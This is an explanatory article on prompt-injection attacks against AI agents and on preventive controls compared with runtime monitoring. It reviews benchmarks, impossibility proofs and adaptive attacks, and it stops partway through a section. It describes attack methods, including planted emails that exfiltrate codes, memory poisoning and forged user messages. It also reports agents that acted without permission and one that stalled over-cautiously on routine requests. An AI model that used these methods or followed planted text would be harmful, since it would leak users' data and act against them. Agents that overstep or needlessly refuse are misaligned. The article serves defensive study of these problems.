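# Can attacks on AI agents be ruled out in advance, and what does runtime monitoring add?

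## What are an AI agent's attack surface, preventive security and runtime monitoring?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a code shell. Agents are useful because they read material that their users have not read and act on it with their users' permissions. This also exposes them to attack, since an attacker may have written the material. Engineers can try to close every route of attack before the agent starts work, and they can watch the agent while it works and step in when something goes wrong. People disagree about whether measures taken in advance can ever be complete, partly because they mean different things by "removing" an attack route.

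### The agent loop

An email assistant is one example of an AI agent. It can read its user's inbox, send mail in the user's name, and use an address book, a web browser and a small memory that lasts between sessions. When the user asks it to summarise the unread mail and answer anything urgent, the model receives this request together with descriptions of its tools. It reasons about what to do first and issues a tool call, which is a request for software outside the model to carry out an action, in this case fetching the unread messages. The software fetches them and adds them to the text the model is working from. The model reads the messages and decides on the next step, which might be a call that sends a reply. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer.

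Nobody wrote that sequence of steps beforehand. An agent decides its workflow as it runs, based on what it has just read, whereas programmers largely fix the workflow of traditional software in advance. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, counts this difference among the main ones between agents and traditional software.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. It treats the user, the model and the surrounding software as trustworthy, and everything a tool returns as possibly hostile. A message in the inbox may come from a colleague or an attacker, and the text alone is not enough to tell which.

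### Prompt injection

Most attacks on agents involve prompt injection, text that makes a model pursue an attacker's goal. It works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no formal marker separating them.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the model's input. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), a vendor's account of its own work, dates a private report of the weakness to 3 May 2022. The public learned of it that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples of the model following commands contained in text submitted for translation. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the weakness a day later. The damage was mostly limited at this stage because the attacker was usually also the user.

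That changed once models began to fetch text for themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect attacks, in which an attacker with no direct access to the model plants instructions in material it will later retrieve. The user is honest and unaware of the attack. Their test application, which resembled the email assistant above, had tools for reading and sending email, searching, looking up contacts in an address book and storing notes. They got it to forward an infected message to those contacts and to save part of an attack in its notes, which compromised a new session when the model read them. They also attacked Bing Chat, a live product, by planting text in a web page open beside the chat window. These demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible, but did not establish how often an attempt would fail.

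### The attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it or extract something from it. The email assistant has at least these ways in:

- messages, which anyone who has the address can send;
- attachments (Kim and colleagues describe an attack called EchoLeak, in which a document inside a company email led an agent to send private data to an attacker's server without the user doing anything);
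- web pages that the assistant opens, including text on them that a human visitor cannot see;
- tool descriptions, which an outside supplier may have written and which the model reads before it has opened a single message;
- memory, where one successful attack can prepare the next;
- other agents, such as a colleague's assistant whose messages land in the same inbox.

Data can also leave through the assistant, most obviously by email. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a search query or a request for a web address can carry data to an attacker too, since the data can be included in the request. A link in the assistant's answer can do the same if the user clicks on it.

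An agent that resists attack at one of these points may be weak at another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models an attacker-controlled tool and placed the same text either in the tool's output or in its description. They compared attack success rates, the share of attacked scenarios in which the attacker's aim was achieved. Gemini-3-Flash's rate was 8.8% with the text in the output and 74.6% with it in the description, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on where the text was placed. The conventional test, which covers only tool outputs, understated a model's worst-case rate by a mean of 9.1 percentage points but a median of 1.4, so it was roughly right for most of these models. Identifying the exceptions requires testing both places.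 Each model's weaker point on three sets of tasks was also its weaker point on a fourth, unseen set in 76.9% of cases.

Every item on the list is also a feature, so removing an assistant's browser or memory reduces its attack surface but also makes it less useful. Kim and colleagues find the same trade-off in all seven design choices they examine, from the sources an agent may read to the actions it may take.

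### Prevention, detection and response

Suppose a message arrives whose text tells the assistant to find a security code elsewhere in the inbox and mail it to a stranger.

A preventive control is a measure, set before the agent runs, that removes or narrows this attack route. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple version in which the model picks the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted text. If the user asks for a summary of some emails, the model can pick just the tool for reading them, and then no email can make it send anything. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from roughly half of the attacked scenarios to 7.5%. The defence cannot rule out every attack, because in 17% of the test cases the tools required for the user's task are also enough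 for the attack. For example, an agent asked to answer any urgent emails needs a tool for sending, which an attack can also use.

Runtime monitoring is useful when the agent needs to keep the permission. It means observing an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions or effects while it runs, in order to block, alert or record. For the email assistant, a detector (a program or model that classifies a text or an action as an attack or as harmless) could scan each message before the model reads it, or compare each outgoing email with what the user asked for. A detector can miss an attack and let the code out, or raise a false alarm and hold up a legitimate reply. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tried stopped the agent whenever it flagged something, and it flagged so much harmless material that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

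Response is what happens after detection. Someone stops the assistant, revokes its access to the mailbox, has the leaked code cancelled, deletes the planted message and any trace of it in the assistant's memory, and repairs the weakness. Blocking the outgoing email is enough if the monitor checks it before it is sent. But if the alert comes from a log that somebody reads the next morning, the email can't be recalled and the stranger has had the code overnight.

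Prevention and monitoring sometimes overlap. Information-flow control, for example, labels data by origin and secrecy and restricts where labelled data may go and what it may influence. An engineer writes the rules in advance, and software enforces them during the run. Kim and colleagues accordingly list CaMeL, a design of this type, under both runtime protection and security by design. A more useful test is whether the defence has to recognise the attack. A detector has to, whereas a rule that the assistant may only write to addresses supplied by the user works however cleverly the planted text is phrased. The rule is therefore a preventive control, even though it acts at run time. As Ma and colleagues note of such designs generally, though, somebody has to specify correctly what the agent is meant to do.

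### Three meanings of removing an attack route

A claim that some defence removes an attack route could mean any of the following:

1. No injected text ever sways the model.
2. No injected text can cause a named harmful effect, for example mail going to a stranger.
3. No harm of any kind can occur.

If engineers remove an assistant's tools for sending mail and opening web addresses, and disable links in its answers, no message can get the security code to a stranger through the assistant, provided that they have found every way out. But the model is still as easy to sway as before, and planted text can still make it misreport a colleague's message or leave one out of the summary. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated deliberately wrong summaries on Bing Chat in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the text of a hotel listing makes the agent recommend that hotel.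 They expect this attack to survive even much stricter isolation, because the attacker needs only the tools the task already uses.

Resisting injected instructions would not prevent all harm either. Kim and colleagues treat malicious data as a separate attack route. For example, a forged invoice with the attacker's account number contains no instruction for the model to resist, and an assistant told to pay the bill would pay it. Models also make mistakes when there is no attacker. So an engineer who guarantees that no mail can leave the mailbox does not contradict a researcher who doubts that any model will ever resist every planted instruction, because their claims are about different things.

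### How researchers measure agent security

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is still a common benchmark, and most of its terms are still in use. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as mailing out a security code. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 attack scenarios. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text in places where an outsider could plausibly write and that the agent has to read to do its task, such as the body of an email.

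Short programs score each run by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterward to check whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark also runs each attacker goal by itself as an ordinary request to check that the agent is capable of it.

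Three numbers come out. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of attacked scenarios in which it still completes the user's task, and in the original definition it must do so without side effects from the attack. Later work such as *SecOPD* (2026) counts the user's task separately, so that one run can be a success for the user and for the attacker. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked scenarios in which the attacker's goal comes about. Some of the 2024 results, for models that are now long out of date, show why the numbers have to stand side by side:

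| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Command-R+ looks the safest by a wide margin, but it also failed three quarters of the ordinary tasks, and a model that cannot carry out the user's instructions is unlikely to carry out an attacker's. A capable model can also look safe because it is too cautious. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions, but its logs showed that it often put off financial actions when the request was vague about the details. The experimenters had to tell it to act without asking for clarification before they could measure its resistance to attacks.

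The rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. *Render Before Reading* tries seven wordings on each pairing of task and goal, and counts the pairing as broken if any of them works. If each wording independently succeeded with probability $p$, the reported rate would be $1-(1-p)^7$, so a 10% chance per attempt would give a 52% rate per pairing. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a cumulative rate, which can only rise as the attacker makes more attempts. Both are reasonable ways to model an attacker who can send more than one email, but their results aren't comparable with a rate from a single attempt.

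Attack success rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they leave to be determined by the material the agent reads. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of scenarios where that material determined which actions to take, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list found online. It succeeded in 63.9% and 43.3% of scenarios in the two groups with more exact requests. People who have an assistant handle their inbox tend to make the vaguer kind of request. AgentDojo's mix has also changed. Version 1.2.1 has 949 scenarios, and by *SecOPD*'s breakdown, all of the growth is in the office workspace, which went from 240 scenarios to 560. Email and calendar tasks therefore count for much more in the benchmark's overall average than they did in 2024.

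A more serious problem is that many evaluations use a single fixed attack template, although AgentDojo's designers meant others to keep adding new attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero using only a language model that cleans each tool result before the agent sees it. They took this mainly as evidence that the benchmark's attacks are weak. Ma and colleagues let the attack adapt, using only whether earlier attempts had worked. The attacker then succeeded in 28.0% of scenarios against one detector that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini.

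Even if a strong attack never succeeded, that would be evidence only about the named effects that AgentDojo's scoring programs check for. If planted text sways the model but the model fails to carry out the harmful call correctly, the benchmark's strict rule counts the run as safe. *Render Before Reading* also reports a relaxed score that includes such failed attempts, which comes closer to measuring whether the model was swayed. If the 949 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound does not hold against attackers, because they do not choose their attacks at random.

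## Does an agent's changeable behaviour make it impossible to close every attack route in advance?

A short version of the argument that it does comes from Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*. An agent's behaviour is "unpredictable, adaptive and non-static", they write, so it is unrealistic to expect engineers to eliminate every attack route beforehand, and agents therefore need runtime monitoring and some means of response. The claim takes up two sentences of a paper about something else, a method for listing and ranking the threats to an agent that watches a computer network, and they do not defend it at length. Laid out as premises, it looks like this:

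1. Nobody can predict everything that an agent will do.
2. Engineers can remove only the attack routes that they foresee.
3. So some attack routes remain when the agent starts work.

The claim about prediction is hard to dispute. But the argument depends on the claim about foresight, which is true of some kinds of harm and false of others.

### Two attacks on a network-monitoring agent

Zambare and colleagues built a prototype that records network traffic, uses a language model to look for anomalies and reports them on a dashboard. They listed ten threats to it, scored each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, and multiplied the three scores. Only resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads the agent with work, reached the maximum of 27. They then tried out two of the threats.

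To test resource exhaustion, the researchers replayed a recorded denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a machine) at 10,000 packets per second. The time between dashboard updates rose from the normal 7 to 8 seconds to more than 13. The paper gives conflicting figures elsewhere, with a normal interval of 5 to 6 seconds in one passage and a roughly 13-fold increase in another.

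The other test used memory poisoning. The agent keeps a file of past attacks and uses it to decide how long to record traffic when something looks wrong. With a clean file, it chose a reasonable time, such as 34 seconds. After Zambare and colleagues manually added 20 false entries for severe attacks, it recorded for much longer, which produced a huge traffic file, slowed detection and used up memory and processing time.

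Neither result depends on unpredictable behaviour. A flood slows any program with limited capacity, and the agent with the false history did what its designers would have expected, recording for longer because its records showed more attacks. Both threats were listed before the tests began, and both have ordinary preventive controls. A cap on incoming traffic addresses the first, and a file permission that stops anyone else from writing to the agent's history addresses the second. Zambare and colleagues recommend controls of this kind. They edited the history file directly, so the test does not show whether an outsider could have done so. They found that this prototype had two open attack routes, but did not show that the routes were impossible to close. They also did not test the rollback and logging they recommend, so the paper has no evidence on how much a response would have helped.

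### Where the change comes from

Several different things make an agent hard to predict, and engineers have more control over some of them than over others.

One reason an agent's behaviour varies is chance. A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same email can produce different behaviour on different days. Engineers can largely remove this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token, but then an attack that works will work every time. Chance mainly helps an attacker who can keep trying, since an attack that usually fails may work on a later attempt. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that where a model separates instructions from data only with some probability, an attacker can run an optimiser to search for text that gets through. Chance makes hardly any difference to proofs about what an agent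 might do. Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which studies gatekeepers that vet programs before they run, treats a random agent as the set of all programs it has some chance of writing.

The range of possible inputs is a bigger problem. Anyone who has the email assistant's address can send it any text, and no set of tests covers more than a tiny share of the possible messages. This would be true even if the model had no randomness and never changed.

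Agents also change over time. The assistant that engineers tested on Monday may behave differently by Friday because it has saved new notes, a supplier has rewritten a tool description, or the provider has replaced the model. A new model can also have a different weak point. Sakib and colleagues found that models differ in whether tool outputs or tool descriptions are the easier way in. Engineers can fix the versions of the model and the tools, control what gets into memory, and repeat their tests after every change. All of this is possible, though it takes time and an assistant that remembers nothing is less useful.

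### Limits that hold whatever the agent does

A program with no network connection cannot send anything over a network, however random or adaptable its behaviour is. Removing the connection therefore closes every attack route that ends in a network transmission, including routes nobody has thought of. The engineer who removes it does not need to predict the program's behaviour or list the ways an attacker might influence it.

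Engineers can therefore remove attack routes they have not foreseen. They do have to foresee the effect they want to prevent and every channel that could produce it, which for the email assistant includes search queries and links as well as outgoing mail. But channels are much easier to list than attack texts, since engineers build most of the channels and attackers write the texts.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a formal version of this. If a monitor has a list of forbidden actions, sees each of a program's actions just before it happens, and can stop it, then the monitor prevents every forbidden action without interfering with anything else. It does not need to predict what the program will do next. The guarantee fails if the monitor misses an action, and they cite research on side channels (unintended ways for information to leak out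 of a system) as a reason to check for this in practice. The guarantee can also fail when the harm lies in the content of an action. If an assistant may send mail but may not send secrets, its monitor must judge the text of each message, and for some rules about text no monitor can always be right.

Researchers have proved similar results for language-model agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) presents a machine-checked theorem that limits how labelled data can influence an agent's results. One variant holds even when the attacker chooses all the untrusted input. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of model behaviours, an agent is secure against leaks if it permanently loses its exposed tools the first time it reads untrusted material.

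Changeable behaviour therefore doesn't make it impossible to rule out a named effect in advance. The argument is stronger when the aim is to rule out harm of any kind, because nobody can list every harmful effect beforehand. It may also hold for the model itself, if closing an attack route means that no text will ever sway the model.

### What undecidability rules out

Some recent papers base the claim of impossibility on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such a property undecidable. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies the theorem to agents and concludes that anyone who governs an agent by analysing its programs will miss violations, raise false alarms, or both. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026)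 gives two examples of undecidable properties: that an agent accesses only approved interfaces, and that it stays within its refund limit.

In computer security, this argument was first made about viruses, and *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gives a short proof. Suppose a detector can always correctly determine whether a program is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of the verdict. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, it infects nothing, and if the detector classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist.

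Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same result from the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Any program $P$ can be built into a larger program that first runs $P$, redirecting its file changes to a temporary copy so that $P$ itself can infect nothing, and then carries out an infection. The larger program infects something only if $P$ stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether $P$ stops, which no algorithm can do for every $P$.

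Both proofs concern a fixed program with no randomness, whose full text the detector can read. Undecidability therefore does not result from changeable behaviour. It applies to a spreadsheet macro as much as to an agent, and people have protected computers with imperfect tools for decades despite it. Evans adds that because real computers have finite memory, one could in theory settle the halting problem for any of them by running the program long enough, but this would take an astronomical number of steps.

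A detector can also avoid the theorem's limit by erring on the side of caution. One that refuses every program lets no virus through, and a less drastic one accepts only programs simple enough to check. Pérez-Acle gives the eBPF verifier as a working example. It checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, some of which are harmless.

Amer and colleagues consider a guard that inspects a model's outputs, and assume that the model can produce every possible string of text. If the policy that defines forbidden outputs is undecidable, any guard that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. However, the model might hardly ever produce most of those permitted outputs. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite list covers all but a tiny fraction $\delta$ of the probability. A guard that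 passes only the permitted outputs on this list blocks every forbidden output, and blocks a permitted one with probability less than $\delta$. Such a guard exists in principle for any policy, but no general method can construct it for an undecidable policy.

The other option is to block calls at run time. No algorithm can determine for every program, from its text alone, whether it will call an unapproved interface. But software at the boundary can refuse such a call when the program makes it, which keeps the agent within the approved interfaces without anyone having to predict its behaviour.

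To test how often the theoretical obstacle would come up, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs in a simple language, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a gatekeeper that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and one that ran them for 128 steps missed none. He then wrote programs that consult a particular gatekeeper and do the opposite of what it predicts, as in the proof about viruses. These defeated every gatekeeper that did not run them for the full allotted time. Random programs in a toy language are a poor guide to the code that agents write, and he makes no claim about deployed systems. The difference between the random programs and the ones written to defeat a gatekeeper is still relevant, because attackers choose what they write with the defence in mind. Cohen had noticed in 1984 that every virus can be caught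 by some detector, but no detector catches every virus. He also thought prevention infeasible only "if widespread sharing is desired", which left open the option of sharing less.

None of this proves that prompt injection can't be prevented. Amer and colleagues do prove that no guard can always recognise harmful messages to an ideal recipient, which has unlimited time and memory and carries out exactly any program a message encodes. They point out that an agent that reads documents is not such a recipient.

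### Why SQL injection had a complete fix

An unlimited variety of hostile text does not by itself make an attack route impossible to close, as SQL injection shows. Websites often build commands in SQL, a database language, from text that visitors type, such as a name. This input is as open-ended as the input to an email assistant, and an attacker can type text that the database executes as part of the command. Programmers can stop this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as an instruction, whatever it contains.

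In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no place for a fix of this type. A database executes commands and stores data, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks, but in his view all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one.

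He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, the established term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can reach. He advises constraining the agent's actions with ordinary software and logging enough to notice attackers while they are still refining their attempts. He also passes on the rule that an agent reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

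This argument rests on how current models work, and it concludes only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) reaches the same view, arguing that the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language makes models both useful and vulnerable. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible for models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. It leaves open whether somebody could build a useful model that does enforce a separation.

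Even that model would not close every attack route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a rule against following any instruction found in data may be too strict, because people use agents to act on what they find. For example, a user who tells the assistant to answer anything urgent wants it to respond to requests in the mail. The assistant then has to decide which requests deserve a response, and it cannot tell from their source because they all came from outside.

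### Requests that look the same whether or not they are genuine

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) starts with the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether the head really approved the refund. If the agent believes such statements, it will pay out on false ones, but if it disregards them, it will ignore real approvals.

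They analyse these cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its context, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and under what conditions it may pass. An attacker can give the agent false information about any of these, such as a forged sender or an invented permission, that would make the action appropriate if it were true. The attacker can also try to sway the agent's judgment without falsifying any of these facts, for instance by describing the harm that will follow if the agent does nothing.

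Their theorem compares two states of the world. In $w^+$ the approval is real and paying the refund is appropriate. In $w^-$ an attacker has made it up and paying is wrong. Let $O(w)$ be everything the agent has to go on when it decides: the messages, its memory, the results of its tool calls and the outcome of any checks. If $O(w^+) = O(w^-)$, the agent has no basis for treating the two states differently, so it pays with the same probability $p$ in both. In the attacked state it wrongly pays with probability $p$, and in the legitimate state it wrongly refuses with probability $1-p$. These add up to 1:

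$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

At least one of the two error rates is therefore a half or more, and an agent without randomness gets one of the two cases wrong every time. Better training can't change this, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent arrives at $p$.

The arithmetic is simple, but the theorem applies only if such a pair of states exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say explicitly that they do not prove one exists in any given deployment. That depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. If the agent can check the approval in the finance department's own records, the two states no longer look the same and the trade-off disappears for that request. A digital signature or a question to the user can have the same effect. They argue that the trade-off will still persist, because attackers can invent an open-ended range of pretexts and each verification method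 covers only some of them. They also expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents grow more autonomous. This forecast is reasonable but does not follow from the proof.

A human clerk with the same email and the same records would face the same trade-off, and so would a completely predictable program. The argument therefore doesn't depend on changeable behaviour, even though it applies more directly to deployed agents than the other impossibility arguments considered here. It also doesn't rule out prevention. A company can set $p$ to zero by never paying refunds based on an email, which closes the attack route but also rejects every genuine request sent by email.

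### How models handle unverifiable claims

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran several experiments on an email assistant to see how often the problem arises in practice. In one, they built 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which was neutral in one email and in the other claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act. They ran two prompt-injection detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen email with the authorisation claim higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The detectors reached 0.43 and 0.59.

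The test was deliberately hard. The emails contained none of the typical phrasing of prompt injection, and the detectors saw only the email, not the user's request. A false claim of authorisation reads just like a true one, so no detector could reliably tell an attack from an honest message using the email alone. The result shows the limits of scanning incoming text, but it is weak evidence about detectors that also see the user's request.

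Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether training against prompt injection helps. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing, but Llama-3.3-70B replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that claimed authority. SecAlign-70B, the same model further trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 85.1% and 88.2%. Claiming authority added only three or four percentage points, so the main fault was that both models often acted without the user's permission, whether or not the email claimed authority. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 prompt injections from a public contest. But when told to report suspicious content, the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of these attacks and SecAlign 54.6%. The test covered only one defence on one model, and they suggest that SecAlign's training may have assumed a simpler setting in which an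 assistant takes no outside action.

In one adaptive attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the attacker and saw the instructions given to the target, a second copy of the same model. The attacker wrote an email, got feedback from a judge on why it had failed, and tried again, in three separate series of up to 15 attempts per scenario. The target sent something without the user's authorisation in 145 of 150 scenarios (96.7%), compared with one (0.67%) for the unrefined emails. Most of the successful emails contained a forged earlier message from the user, which the model took as the user's own words. Without any adjustment, the same emails also succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

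The attacker had a generous limit of 45 attempts per scenario, but this explains only part of the gap, since the first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. Two features of the set-up matter more. First, a scenario counted as broken as soon as the assistant sent any email, even a harmless one. Second, the assistant was told to act on trusted, verified policies but had no way to verify one, and it was told not to ask the user whether to send. The experiment therefore measures an agent without any of the checks that would defeat the theorem. A fixed rule that the assistant may send mail only when the user's current request calls for it would have stopped all 145 attacks, but it would also have stopped the assistant from acting on permissions the user really had given earlier.

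Attacks that used persuasion alone, without forged quotations, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke the rule against inventing permissions, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as a rough indication.

Two further experiments had no attacker. In 300 scenarios, a user delegated some tasks to the agent without spelling out what was excluded, and a colleague later asked for something outside that scope. The agent had either no earlier dealings with the colleague or a history of one to ten legitimate requests. In another 100 scenarios, a single email thread combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outside contact. The experimenters varied whether the user had explicitly said that external messages needed approval.

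| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, without history | With history | Unauthorised external messages, no stated boundary | With stated boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | not reported | not reported | 65% | 12% |

History helped every model in the comparison without making them overcautious, since they still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests. However, an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges can shape what the agent later treats as normal. Explicit boundaries helped more, and the user needed only one sentence to state them. There were no violations in 100 scenarios, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%, and nobody was trying to persuade the agent to ignore the boundary.

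### What each policy costs

Since an agent facing indistinguishable requests must make one error or the other, the sensible choice depends on what each error costs. Suppose that a company's agent receives a stream of payment requests that all look alike. Attackers have forged 1% of them. Acting on a forgery costs 5,000, and blocking a genuine request costs 20 in delay and annoyance. If the agent acts with probability $p$, the average cost per request is

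$$0.01 \times 5{,}000 \times p + 0.99 \times 20 \times (1-p) = 50p + 19.80(1-p).$$

Always acting costs 50 per request and always blocking costs 19.80. Any mixture of the two costs an amount in between, so none is cheaper than always blocking. With these figures the company should block every request, even though 99 of every 100 are genuine.

Acting has the lower expected loss once fewer than about 0.4% of requests, or one in 251, are forgeries. But attackers decide how many forgeries to send, and they are likely to send more to an agent that always pays. Amer and colleagues give a general lower bound on the loss. If a share $\alpha$ of uses comes from an attacker who succeeds with probability $\sigma$ and causes a loss of at least $\lambda$, then the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however rarely the safeguard errs on ordinary traffic. In this example, the bound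 is $0.01 \times 1 \times 5{,}000 = 50$.

Asking the user does better than either policy. If each question counts as a loss of 1 in time and attention and the user always answers correctly, the average loss falls to 1 per request. This is consistent with the theorem, because the user's answer gives the agent information that distinguishes the genuine request from the forgery. The user does not have to be very reliable. If users approve a share $e$ of the forgeries and never reject a genuine request, the average loss is $1 + 50e$, which is lower than the loss from blocking as long as they catch more than about 62% of the forgeries. If users approve everything without reading it, the loss rises to 51, slightly more than if the agent had carried out every request without asking.

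## How well do trained models and filters hold against attackers who adapt?

An email assistant would be much safer if its model ignored nearly all planted instructions, even if a well-forged approval occasionally fooled it. Developers have tried to achieve this by changing the model or the text that reaches it, without changing the agent's tools or permissions. Many of these defences had published attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 defences, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The leading models have since become harder to attack, but it is difficult to say how much harder because many of the newer figures again come from replaying stored attacks.

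### Four kinds of defence

The easiest defence to add is prompting, which changes only the wording of the model's input. In spotlighting, developers put special markers around the trusted text and tell the model to pay extra attention to it. In prompt sandwiching, they repeat the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the model rereads it before acting. Both methods assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. If so, a reminder of the task should help whatever the injection contains.

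Developers can also train an existing model further on examples that contain attacks, so that it learns to keep doing what the user asked. StruQ and Meta SecAlign work this way. No training set can include every attack, but models often perform well on examples that weren't in their training data. Developers hope that training on a varied enough set of attacks will teach the model not to follow instructions found in data, including in attacks it hasn't seen.

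A filter leaves the model unchanged and blocks any input or output that a separate detector flags. Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and PIGuard are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary detector. One detector can protect many different agents, and it should catch new attacks if they have features found in known attacks but not in harmless text.

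Hidden-signal checks depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a second model a secret key and instructs it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has evidently diverted it from its task. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. A tool call that the user's request caused should disappear in the second run. If the agent makes the same call again, the material it read probably caused the call, and MELON flags an injection. In principle, these checks should generalise better than a filter because they test for the effect of an injection rather than its wording.

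### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Most developers had tested their defences on a fixed collection of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead made the usual assumption in computer security, that the attacker knows how the system works and can afford a lot of computing. All their attackers worked in a loop. They proposed a text, scored how close it came to the goal, kept the most promising candidates and used them to produce new ones. The candidates came from four sources:

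- a calculation, from the model's internals, of which changes in wording would help (Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable and used it on only one defence);
- an attacking model that they trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for texts that came closer to the goal;
- a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario;
- people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, where they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text.

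Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the 12 defences on agents, using 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The table shows the search's results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, except in the last row, where the defence is itself a model. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template. The search counts as successful in a scenario if any of its tries worked.

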